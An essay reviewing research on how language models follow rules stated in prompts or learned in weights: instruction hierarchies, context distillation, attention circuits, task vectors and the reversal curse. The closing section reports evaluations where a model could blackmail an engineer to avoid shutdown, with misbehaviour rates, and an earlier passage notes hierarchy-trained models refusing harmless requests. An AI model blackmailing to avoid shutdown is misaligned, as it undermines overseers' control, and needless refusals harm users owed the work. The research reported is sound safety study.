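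In "The Instruction Hierarchy" (2024), Wallace et al. made training examples for both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

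For tasks such as summarising a text, the researchers used *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. They gave a model a system message telling it to treat any instructions in the text as part of the data, discarded the cases where it failed, and trained on the remaining answers without that message. The rule stated in the prompt thus became a disposition in the weights. This resembles adopting a rule, but accepting the sentence was not enough to make the disposition last; training had to change the weights. The trained model kept to the ranking of instructions much better, though it sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

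Such refusals are a sign that a model is responding to an instruction's rank without considering its content. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests for this using all ten pairings of five instruction ranks. Each prompt with conflicting instructions is matched with one that differs only in that the lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher-ranked one. A model that always ignored lower-ranked instructions would pass on the conflicting prompts and fail on the compatible ones.

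Models still differ widely in how they rank system and user messages. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on harmless conflicts between the two over formatting, wording and style. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user message, and for others it made no difference which message contained an instruction. Within the Gemma-4 family, larger models gave the system message more priority.

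One possible cause is the judgements used in training. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) mentions that a reward model can learn from the preferences of other AI systems as well as those of people. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when system and user messages conflict, AI judges tend to prefer the response that follows the user and violates the system prompt. Most of them did significantly worse than random guessing on examples from a set where such conflicts are common. A developer who relied on these judges could end up training a model to rank user messages above the system prompt, the reverse of what was intended.

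### What kind of cause tuning is

When someone presses a doorbell and it rings, the press caused the ring, but so did the electrician who connected the button to the bell. Instruction tuning is like the electrician's work. It happens before the prompt exists and doesn't concern the particular rule the prompt states, such as one about zorps or thirty-day refunds. The prompt is like the press, except that a doorbell makes the same sound whoever presses it, whereas a model's response depends on what the prompt says. Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining had already established most of the connection between instructions and responses.

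Instruction tuning is therefore a concrete example of how accepting a statement might simply cause a practice, as the reply suggests. The weights already connect the stated rule to the practice before the prompt arrives, as view one holds. But this doesn't show that the rule is only a premise, because Turing's machine acts on "Do your homework now" without treating it as a premise for anything further.

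It is harder to determine whether tuning teaches a model to be guided by a stated rule or only to conform to it. Every training signal concerns what the model writes. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's responses could not tell whether a good response came from the content of the request or from a habit that happened to suit it, so tuning directly rewards only conformity. It also favours using the content of requests, since no fixed habit could produce good responses to thousands of different ones, but the model can still rely on a habit wherever it gives the same results.

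Tuned models show habits that override the content of an instruction. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) gave twenty tuned models multiple-choice questions and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the label of the right option. On average, the models scored 42% when the labels were letters and 63% when they were numbers. A version of Microsoft's Phi-3 with 14 billion weights scored 0% with letters and 64% with numbers. The questions were the same, so a model guided by the instruction's content should do about equally well with either kind of label. The largest Qwen model nearly did, scoring 80% and 84%, so the problem varies between models.

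*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes a more direct test. Each model gets the same input twice, once with the usual instruction and once with an unusual one. For a film review, the instructions might be "Say whether this review is positive or negative" and "Give the opposite of the correct label". A model that gives the usual answer both times has ignored the second instruction, however good it is at judging reviews.

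A model that passes such tests with many different instructions is sensitive to their content, but that sensitivity is not enough for guidance in Boghossian and Wright's sense. Whether the model used the rule to reach its answers depends on what happens inside the network.

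## What happens inside the network when a prompted rule is applied

Researchers have traced what happens inside open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma when they apply a rule.

The four views predict different things inside the network. On view one, the network should look up the zorp rule much as it looks up "Tam is blick", using learned machinery that works for any rule. View two predicts the same lookup, since an interpreter has to fetch a line before running it, but the fetched line should then determine what the network does with the facts. View three predicts that reading the rule leaves behind a state with the same effect as the rule, so the network would still apply the rule if we then deleted the sentence. On view four, the network should have no general machinery for rules, and the parts that produce the answer should vary with the words and how familiar they are.

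### Copying activity between runs

Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each computing its own mixture of information from the text so far. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, has 448 heads. To find out which heads matter for a problem, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copy activity from one run into the other.

*A Implies B* (2024), by Hong and colleagues at Purdue University and Google, is a later version of their paper "How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems". Their problems look like this:

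- Rules: K or M implies P. S implies T.
- Facts: K is true. M is false. S is true.
- Question: what is the truth value of P?

A second prompt asks about T and is otherwise identical. Worked examples earlier in both prompts show the model to answer with a short proof that starts from the relevant fact. The proof about P should therefore start with "K", and the proof about T with "S".

Suppose we save one head's output while the model reads the question about T, then paste it over the same head's output while the model reads the question about P. If this makes the model more likely to answer "S", that head was carrying information about which rule the question concerned. This technique, called *activation patching*, gives better evidence than observing where a head attends, because we change one thing and measure the effect.

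To check whether a group of heads is enough, researchers can freeze all the other heads at the outputs they had on the question about T. If the model still starts its proof about P with "K", the unfrozen heads are enough. A group that passes such tests is called a *circuit*. Neither test is perfect, because another head may take over from the one researchers changed, and later layers receive a mixture of signals that no real prompt would produce.

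### Heads that find the rule and the fact

Hong and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 9 billion and 27 billion weights. They studied the moment just before the model writes the first letter of its proof. By then it has to have found the right rule, checked the facts and chosen one of them, with no written reasoning to help. In the 9-billion-weight model, 13 heads in four groups did most of this:

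| Group of heads | Number | Where a typical head directs its attention | Normal preference kept without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | Over 85% to the conclusion of the relevant rule | −97% |
| Rule-moving | 3 | About 50% to the letter in the question | −40% |
| Fact-processing | 4 | About 60% to the relevant fact | 17% |
| Decision | 2 | About 80% to the letter that starts the proof | −111% |

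The groups work roughly in that order. Rule-locating heads bring information about the relevant rule to the letter in the question. Rule-moving heads carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write. Fact-processing heads then pick out the fact, and decision heads pick out the letter.

The last column comes from the freezing test. It shows the model's preference for the right letter over the other one as a percentage of its preference in an ordinary run. The preference is measured in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. With every head frozen, the preference reverses to −100%. With only the 13 heads free, it returns to 94% of normal, and with the similar circuit free in Mistral-7B, it returns to 98%. Leaving out any one group of heads removes most of the effect.

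The test froze only attention heads, so the feed-forward networks between them ran as usual. It also measured only what depends on the letter in the question, so it missed the large amount of preparatory work that earlier layers do identically for both questions. The result therefore doesn't show that 13 heads do 94% of the reasoning. Hong and colleagues describe verifying that a reasoning circuit is sufficient as a major open problem.

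Further experiments support the labels in the table. In one, Hong and colleagues swapped the order of the two rules, which does not change the right answer. When they copied in only the signals from the swapped prompt that direct a head's attention, the rule-locating heads had the largest effect, and the model's preference for the right answer fell. In another, they swapped the truth values of K and M, which does change the right answer, and the fact-processing heads were the ones that responded.

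The models did little with the rules and facts until they reached the question, which Hong and colleagues call lazy reasoning. Like a Prolog system, they worked back from the question. Hong and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer only on such problems. It applied the rules equally well, answering almost perfectly, but in a different way. Its layers mixed reading the facts with planning the proof, and for one type of question the second layer already contained the start of the answer.

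### How far this covers the question about Tam

Answering the question about Tam takes three steps: matching the general rule to Tam, checking its conditions and drawing the conclusion. The fact-processing heads correspond fairly well to checking conditions. In the larger Gemma model, Hong and colleagues found additional heads that attend to the word "and" or "or" in the rule. That word determines whether one true condition is enough.

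The rule-locating heads do only part of the matching. They find the rule whose conclusion mentions the letter in the question, but a rule like "K or M implies P" is already about particular letters, so the model does not have to apply a general rule to a particular case. The main analysis does not cover detachment, because it stops at the first letter of the proof, and the model writes that P is true only later. Hong and colleagues found, however, that the two smaller models reuse their rule-locating and decision heads when they write out the rule.

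### A syllogism by elimination

Syllogisms do contain general statements. Kim, Valentino and Freitas looked for a circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million weights, and reported it in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024). They gave it unfinished arguments such as "All F are G. All G are H. Therefore, all F are", which should end with "H". The circuit works in a surprising way:

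1. Early heads find the earlier "All F are" and favour repeating what came after it, which gives the wrong answer, "G".
2. Other heads detect that G occurs in both premises.
3. A head in the middle of the network lowers the score of "G".
4. Later heads copy "H" to the end of the text, and "H" wins.

Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction and contrast it with how an expert would apply rules of inference. Their tests showed that the circuit was necessary and sufficient for the model's usual performance on arguments made of letters. It also worked for different letters and for numbers, so it did not rely on associations between particular words. But crossing out a repeated term is not modus ponens either, though someone who looked only at the answers could easily mistake one for the other.

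The circuit was also necessary and sufficient for every form of syllogism on which the model scored at least 60%, but only four of the 15 valid forms tested met that threshold. One of the others resembles the question about Tam because it applies a general statement to particular cases: "All G are H. Some F are G. Therefore, some F are". The model completed this form correctly 43% of the time.

When Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with ordinary words, other heads interfered. The subject of the conclusion should not affect whether "H" scores higher than "G". Changing it had almost no average effect with letters but a large one with words, and the circuit alone could not restore the model's performance when the premises were false. View four predicts this kind of dependence on content. Kim and colleagues found similar suppression in several other model families, but most of those models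 were also small, with at most 1.5 billion weights.

### A state that carries a task

The circuit studies follow a model that still has the rule in front of it. A different kind of experiment takes the prompt away and keeps a piece of the activity that it produced. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, worked with prompts that show a rule through examples, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the next word should be "Yellow". Their procedure was:

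1. Give the model the examples followed by an unrelated query, such as "Plum →".
2. Save the activity at the last arrow, partway through the network. This is the *task vector*.
3. Start a new run with only "Corn →", and replace the activity at its arrow, in the same layer, with the saved vector.

The model now answers "Yellow", although the new run contains no examples. The vector can't contain the answer for corn, because the model produced it before receiving that query. Across 18 simple tasks and several open models, the procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the models' accuracy with the examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the vector, they reached only 10 to 20%.

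The vector can override the prompt. Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of changing verbs to the past tense and inserted a vector for changing them to "-ing" forms. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector a little under 80% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, made a similar vector from the outputs of a few attention heads (ten in GPT-J). They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task and called the sum of these averages a function vector. Adding the vector while the model processed prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. They counted only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of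 an existing ability the vector restores.

A vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. In one sentence that called for a synonym of a given word, GPT-J with the vector added still produced the word's opposite about half the time.

View three predicts this result, which, unlike the implicit weight update, is not guaranteed by arithmetic for every network. But Todd and colleagues say that the vector triggers a procedure elsewhere in the model, much as a program can call a function by name, rather than performing the task itself. GPT-J could already produce many antonyms, so the vector only had to select an existing ability, as the weight patch for addition did. A vector for the zorp rule would also have to carry the new connection between the words.

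It is also unclear how a model builds these vectors. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector might be closer to a blended example than to a rule, and later layers would still have to determine how to use it.

Logical words seem harder to carry in this way. To understand "not", a reader has to notice the word and work out its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted vectors for both tasks from GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. The best vectors for finding the negative word kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples. Vectors for finding the scope kept 0 to 50%, depending on the model and the form of the answer. Some of the difference may come from answer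 length, since the scope is usually several words long, but the scope vectors also did badly when the model only had to give the last word of the scope.

### Whether an instruction produces the same state

All these vectors came from examples, but the zorp rule is a statement and most rules in prompts are instructions. The instruction "Map a country to its capital" and a list of countries with their capitals set the same task, so a model might turn both into the same internal state. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 50 tasks with small Llama and OLMo models in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*

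In the best models, function vectors extracted from written instructions raised accuracy on prompts without any instruction from below 20% to above 50%. So a written instruction, like a set of examples, can produce an internal state that can be transferred to other prompts. However, the two states came mostly from different attention heads. Of the 20 heads that mattered most for each kind of prompt, instructions and examples shared seven in the 3-billion-weight Llama models and four in the 8-billion-weight ones.

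Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information. This evidence is weak, since adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some cases. Davidson and colleagues also say they can't rule out a common state that their method missed.

Their results fit the idea that tuning makes a model use abilities it already has. Vectors from instructions worked much better in tuned models than in base models. But when they added a vector from a tuned model to the corresponding base model, three of the base models did almost as well as their tuned versions, though the smaller Llama models hardly benefited. Those three could evidently do the task once they had the right internal signal, which tuning had taught their counterparts to produce from an instruction.

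### Heads that handle variables

Gottlieb and colleagues cited research suggesting that transformers lack variable binding. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found evidence of it in one transformer, Llama 3 70B. They gave the model two examples of a pattern made from arbitrary words, such as "lamp frog lamp" and "tree cup tree", followed by "salt door". The correct answer is "salt", but it would be "door" if the examples were "lamp frog frog" and "tree cup cup". The model got 95% of these problems right.

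Yang and colleagues identified three stages. In early layers, some attention heads represent a word by its role in the pattern, such as "same as the first word". Heads in the middle layers then predict the role of the missing word, and heads in later layers fetch the word that has that role in the unfinished example.

To separate roles from words, the experiment used pairs such as "lamp frog lamp" and "frog lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but the final "lamp" repeats the first word in one and the second word in the other. Copying the activity at that final word from one prompt into the other made the model complete the new example according to the pattern of the prompt the activity came from. Disabling the most important attention heads of any one stage reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero, while disabling the same number of less important heads in the same layers had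 little effect.

This looks a lot like schematic substitution. The model works out a general pattern and then fills it with words it has not seen in that pattern. The middle-layer heads were also largely the ones that produce function vectors, which suggests that a portable state can specify an operation on variables. However, the roles were not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs kept some trace of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why a model's reasoning depends partly on the subject matter.

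In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern to see when such heads develop. To test for the heads, they replaced the activity that marks a word's role with the activity for the other role and counted how often the network switched to the answer the other pattern required. Networks trained on varied data switched nearly every time.

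In one experiment, Li and Webb made the training data less varied by letting each word play only one role. The networks still answered new problems of the same kind almost perfectly, but they hardly ever switched, so they were probably relying on what they had learned about each word. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks with a small vocabulary failed, but those with a large one still succeeded.

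View four was therefore roughly true of some of these networks and false of others, although their ordinary test scores were almost the same. The difference came mainly from the variety of the training data. Even networks without attention learned to handle roles when the data were varied enough. The variety of the training data may also help explain why the network Goodale and Mascarenhas tested treated green and yellow differently.

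These patterns involve repetition. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested LLMs on rules built from "and", "or" and "not", such as an object being "wudsy" if it is blue or small but not both. The LLMs had to work out the rule from labelled examples. Their answers matched people's at least as well as those of earlier computer models with logical operators built in, though this does not show how the LLMs represent the rules.

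An unfinished study, *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), examined the internal activity of a small Llama model doing the same task. Changing that activity in ways that altered how the model sorted an object did not alter the rule it reported. But changing the label the model had just written changed the reported rule about 90% of the time, so the model may have been making up a rule to fit its label. These results are preliminary and cover only a few rules, but they are a reason not to treat the rule a model reports as evidence about the mechanism.

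### Fetched text and portable states

A written rule is operative in the sense of the two-levels reply if the network finds it, applies it and uses the result to answer. Hong and colleagues largely show this for one-step problems about letters. The same few attention heads work for different letters, for either rule and for either order of the rules, as we would expect of an interpreter. This is hard to explain on view four, although the syllogism circuit shows that an older and smaller model can reach some right answers in a cruder way.

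A defender of view one can reply that the heads fetch facts as well as rules, so the rule is just one more thing the network looks up. But information about the rule helps determine which fact the later heads use, whereas the facts do not determine which rule the earlier heads find. The rule therefore governs a step from the facts to the answer, which is what makes a rule operative. This favours view two, though not decisively, because the letter in the question also directs the later heads and nobody would call it a rule.

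Task vectors support view three, but for a different kind of prompt. They show that a prompt can produce a state that still works after the prompt is removed, mostly for tasks the model could already do. One possible explanation for all these results is that models can turn a familiar task into a state that works without the prompt, while unfamiliar content has to stay in the text, where attention heads can fetch it. The poor results of the weight patches for made-up dictionaries also fit this explanation. Nobody seems to have tested it directly on a stated rule with invented words.

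The circuits for logical inference come from models with 345 million to 27 billion weights, and today's leading models are far more capable. The 27-billion-weight Gemma model already differed from the smaller one, since some of its fact-processing heads affected the answer directly without going through the decision heads. Hong and colleagues could analyse it only partially because a full analysis needed too much computing power. Their problems needed one rule at a time, and the two smaller models wrote correct proofs for only about 70% and 83% of them. On long problems, current models write out many steps, and a circuit for one step would not show how they choose the next.

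A modified version of Hendel and colleagues' experiment could settle more of this. Researchers would save a model's internal state while it answers the question about Tam, then insert that state into a run whose prompt contains facts about Lom but not the zorp rule. If the model answers "yes" when Lom is a blick zorp, but not when Lom is a zorp that isn't blick, the state carries the rule and the model no longer needs the sentence stating it. If the model gets both cases right only when that sentence is in the prompt, the network applies the rule by retrieving it from the prompt.

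## Whether a rule behaves the same in the prompt and in the weights

If a prompt acts as a temporary change to the weights, as view three claims, a rule should cover the same cases whether a model reads it in a prompt or learns it in training. The formula for the implicit update does not guarantee this, because it allows a different weight change for each query, while training makes one change for all queries. A mismatch would therefore be consistent with the formula, but it would be evidence against the further claim that rules in a prompt and rules in the weights are the same kind of thing.

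Since 2022, researchers have tested whether a rule behaves the same in the prompt and in the weights by giving models the same information in each place, then asking questions whose answers follow from that information but are not stated in it.

### Rules and resemblance

Suppose you learn that a round red object and a round blue one are both zibs, and that a square blue one is a fep. If you classify by shape, a square red object is a fep. But it shares its colour with one of the zibs and its shape with the fep, so someone who classifies by overall similarity would have to guess.

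Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, tested small transformers on an abstract version of this problem. To put the three examples in the weights, they trained a network on them with fixed labels. To put them in the context, they first trained a network on many short problems whose labels kept changing, so that it had to use the labels in its input, and then included the three examples in that input. The networks always followed the rule when the examples were in the weights, but chose each label about half the time when the examples were in the context, as pure similarity would predict.

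This difference did not hold up in language models. If it were a difference in kind, it would favour view one, since the weights would hold a rule while the context held only examples to compare. Chan and colleagues gave a model with 70 billion weights the same problem in words, using shapes, colours and made-up labels, and it partly followed the rule. A 7-billion-weight model did so less, and a 1-billion-weight model went almost purely by similarity. When they trained a small network on problems that only a rule could solve, it began to follow rules from its context too. So the difference came from what the networks had been trained on, much as Li and Webb later found that varied training data made small networks track a word's role. Chan and colleagues did not test what the language models had learned in their weights, because that would have meant controlling their training data. Nobody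 stated the rule to any of these networks.

### The reversal curse

A model that learns in training that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space may be unable to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* with invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on thirty paraphrases of each fact, always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in both the training sentences and the question, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time. When the name came first in both, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time. When the question reversed the training order, accuracy fell to 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

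Using larger models or adding other facts in both orders to the training data did not help models trained on "A is B" infer that B is A. Yet a model such as GPT-4 easily makes this inference when "A is B" is in the prompt. The fact therefore supported fewer conclusions in the weights than in a prompt.

Their last experiment matters more here, because it used instructions. They fine-tuned Llama models on one of two wordings of the same rule:

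- Answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web".
- Answer with "Charlotte's Web" when you see "What was your favorite book as a child?"

Each dataset had 1,100 such rules. For 1,000 of them, it also included the question followed by its answer, so that the models could learn to act on the instructions. On the remaining 100 questions, models trained on the first wording answered correctly more than 80% of the time. Those trained on the second answered correctly less than 7% of the time, a rate that Berglund and colleagues attributed to chance.

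Reversal failures probably arise because training adjusts the weights to predict each token from the ones before it. A sentence that puts the answer first therefore trains the model to predict the question from the answer. When the sentence is in the prompt instead, attention can draw on any part of it as the model responds. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled data. It attributes the failures to the order of the training text rather than to trouble understanding inverse relations, and it reports that training on both orders largely removes them.

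This casts doubt on the idea that a rule becomes operative by getting into the weights. Both wordings state the same rule, and the models had plenty of training on each. Even the 80% is less impressive than it looks, because in that wording the answer follows the question, so a model that had learned only which words come next would also get it right. View four describes these trained models better than it describes a model with the rule in its prompt.

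Failing to reverse a sentence is not always a mistake, since "cats are mammals" does not imply that all mammals are cats. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts only questions that a valid inverse relation supports, such as "child of" for "parent of".

A different training method can teach models to answer reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of each sentence and trained models to fill them in, so the models sometimes had to predict the beginning from the end. On the invented celebrities, a Gemma model trained this way answered 45.0% of reversed questions and an older model, BERT, answered 86.4%. With ordinary training, accuracy was near zero. When the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0%.

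They then looked at the networks' internal activity to see whether the models now stored a single fact that they could read in both directions, and it seems they did not. The activity for a fact and for its reverse was far apart, and a simple classifier could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from steps to certain other stored facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues think the models stored the reverse as a second entry, though the study looked only for simple, linear connections between the two. If so, training taught the models both the fact and its reverse, but not how to infer the reverse from the fact.

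### The same facts in both places

Berglund and colleagues mainly studied fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison directly. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents, or put the documents in its prompt, and then scored it on which of several answers it found most probable. (They used only an eighth of the documents in the prompt for the largest sets, because the model got confused by very long ones.)

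The model with the facts about the invented celebrities in its prompt got nearly all the reversed questions right. The fine-tuned model got almost none, because it preferred names that had been the right completion for some training sentence, whatever the question. The gap was smaller for comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", perhaps because nonsense words make a long prompt harder to use.

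Syllogisms come closer to the question about Tam. The model was trained on pairs of premises such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." and tested on whether it concluded that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning brought the model above chance, but putting the premises in the prompt worked much better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning succeeded where a simple chain of associations happens to give the valid answer, which it does not for most forms of syllogism. The prompt also did better in early tests on a made-up procedure for transforming expressions, a little like taking a derivative, especially when there were few examples.

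In a larger set of documents about 110 invented categories, however, fine-tuning alone gave some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the set pointed to the same answers. Some questions stayed hard whether the documents were in the prompt or used for fine-tuning, such as those about categories for which the documents gave only the parent category. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model.

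Other work finds an advantage for the weights. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models the grammar of artificial languages through examples, using up to 32 in the comparison across models. On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning beat examples in the prompt for most models and was roughly level for the rest. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) criticized earlier comparisons for using models of different sizes. With size and number of examples held equal, they found that fine-tuned models could also do well on data unlike their training data. These results concern patterns learned from examples, whereas the prompt's advantage shows most clearly when the model has to draw a conclusion from a statement.

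Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to close the gap. They had a model read the documents in a prompt and write down what followed from them, including reversals, and added these conclusions to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set matched or beat putting the documents in the prompt in many of the tests. So a weight change can have much the same effect as the prompt, but it comes from training on a statement together with its consequences. These experiments count against view three if it means that reading a sentence is like briefly training on that sentence.

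### When a trained fact yields its implications

Models can sometimes draw further conclusions from facts they were trained on. In *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model, on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". They then asked it what language people speak in the city where John Doe lives, which required combining the new fact with something the model already knew. The right answer's average rank among the possible answers went from about 9 before fine-tuning to 0, the top rank, afterwards.

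A model can have a fact in its weights and state it on request but still be unable to use it, depending on which layers store it. When Feng and colleagues kept the first two-thirds of the layers fixed during fine-tuning, the model stored the facts in the remaining layers and could repeat them perfectly, but the average rank of "Japanese" and the other implied answers worsened to 6.5. The later layers retrieve "Tokyo" too late for the network to then look up the language. The pattern reversed for facts that link a city to a person, tested with questions that name a landmark in the city. For those, the model needed the later layers.

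They also asked how a network comes to draw implications at all. They invented two relations, the verbs "dax" and "wug", and gave each city an animal, so that anyone who daxes Tokyo wugs the tiger. Then they trained the model on 80 people, varying the order:

1. If the facts ("John Doe dax Tokyo") came before the implications ("John Doe wug the tiger"), or the two were mixed, the model could later learn that a new person daxes Tokyo and conclude that this person wugs the tiger.
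2. If all the implications came first, it could not, although it had learned every training sentence just as well.

Their explanation is that training on an implication teaches the network to look up a fact only if it has already learned that fact. In a further test, they took the change in weights from training on implications and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different facts about the same people. The average rank of the implications of those other facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. The change transferred some of the original answers too, but mostly an ability to get from one sentence to another.

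This is the best example so far of an operative rule in the weights. The model learned from cases, without being told the rule, to infer that whoever daxes a city wugs its animal, and it then applied that inference to people it had not encountered before. The adoption problem has a counterpart here, because a fact that training puts in the weights is of little use until the network also has a way to use it.

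### Training a network to rely on its context

The prompt about Tam works only if a model can use words its weights store nothing about. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2025) studies how networks gain and lose this ability. It replaces the noun and the adjective in sentences such as "The dog is happy" with random vectors, then checks whether the network's activity still shows which is which. Position in the sentence is enough to tell them apart, without any knowledge of the words. BERT models could do this early in training but had lost the ability completely by the end. As training stored more information about each word in the word's own vector, the networks came to rely on that information instead of the sentence.

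Anand and colleagues could control whether a small network relied on stored knowledge about particular words or on the sentence it was given. When they wiped its table of word vectors every thousand training steps, the network could not rely on stored knowledge and kept its ability to use the sentence. When they stopped wiping after a while, it used stored knowledge for common words and the sentence for rare ones, and the balance depended on when they stopped. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large while replacing about a tenth of the tokens with random vectors. That model did far better than one with ordinary fine-tuning on a simple valid syllogism with a random vector as its subject.

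The software usually splits an invented word like "zorp" into familiar pieces, so the word is less unfamiliar to a current model than a random vector would be. Still, the experiments show that a network's use of a sentence in its input depends on its training and can disappear even while its performance on ordinary text keeps improving.

### Context distillation

Developers often want the effect of a prompt without the prompt. Context distillation, which Wallace and colleagues used to teach a model to ignore instructions inside data, does this in four steps:

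1. Write a prompt C that contains the rule, and collect requests to which it might apply.
2. Run the model on each request x with C in front, and save its responses.
3. Delete C.
4. Train the model to give the same responses to x alone.

In its exact form, the training reduces a measure of how far the new model without the prompt is from the old model with it. If p is the old model's probability for a response y, and q is the new model's, the measure for one request is:

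> sum over responses y of p(y | C, x) × log( p(y | C, x) / q(y | x) )

The measure is zero only when the two models agree. Suppose the rule is "Answer in French" and only two responses are possible, "oui" and "yes". With the rule in its prompt, the old model gives "oui" a probability of 90%. Without the rule in its prompt, the model being trained starts at 10%, and the measure is about 1.76 (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability of "oui" to 80%, the measure falls to about 0.04. In practice, developers often just train on the saved responses, which pushes the model in the same direction.

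Deleting the instruction in step 3 is essential. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, trained small transformers on sorting tasks and found a trade-off between flexibility and memory. When a network could work out the answer from its context, it made few errors, so training changed its weights little and it retained less. Leaving "Answer in French" in every training prompt would cause the same problem, because the model would already answer in French and have almost nothing to learn.

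Distillation trains the model on the behaviour a rule produced for the collected requests, not on the rule itself, so much of the rule can be lost. Suppose the rule is "Refund only orders less than thirty days old", and every order in the collection is either under ten days old or over ninety. The saved responses then fit a cutoff of twenty days as well as one of thirty. The prompted model can read the correct cutoff in its prompt, but the distilled model may learn a different one. It may also be unable to tell a customer what the policy is, because it never trained on the statement. If the model misapplied the rule in step 2, distillation also trains the mistake into the weights, unless someone removes the bad responses first.

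Training on the statement itself has the opposite weakness. Berglund and colleagues trained models on text that gave the instruction many times, and the models often did not act on it. Lampinen and colleagues combine the two approaches by training on the original documents and on what a model could infer with those documents in its prompt.

### Documents that state how a model should behave

Anthropic has written a long document, which it calls a constitution, about how its Claude models should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to get such rules into the weights. Its main test puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

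They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI did the right thing, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Then they used a form of context distillation, adding instructions to the system prompt while a model wrote the responses and removing them before training. These responses tended to discuss the ethics of the situation and the AI's values, whereas the earlier ones had often just passed over the chance to misbehave. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and a dataset about three times as large cut it to about 1%.

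The AI behaves well in both sets of training data, so the difference must come from what else the responses contain. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. That is plausible, though the added instructions may have improved the responses in other ways. Their conclusion is about which text makes good training data, and it does not show that the trained model acts for the reasons it has learned to give. Those reasons were explanations addressed to the user, not private reasoning.

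More surprisingly, the model did as well on the test after training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice as it did after training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. So a rule that one model could read while writing the training data shaped how another model behaved without the rule in its prompt.

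Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, and then on ordinary chats. In the best case, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents taught the content of the constitution better than chats with the same content. They warn that a model may memorise the constitution without internalising it, like Ryle's pupil.

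The evidence on how far such training generalises is mixed. The model trained to give advice also did best on a broader, older set of automated checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations, so its low score on the test was a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour.

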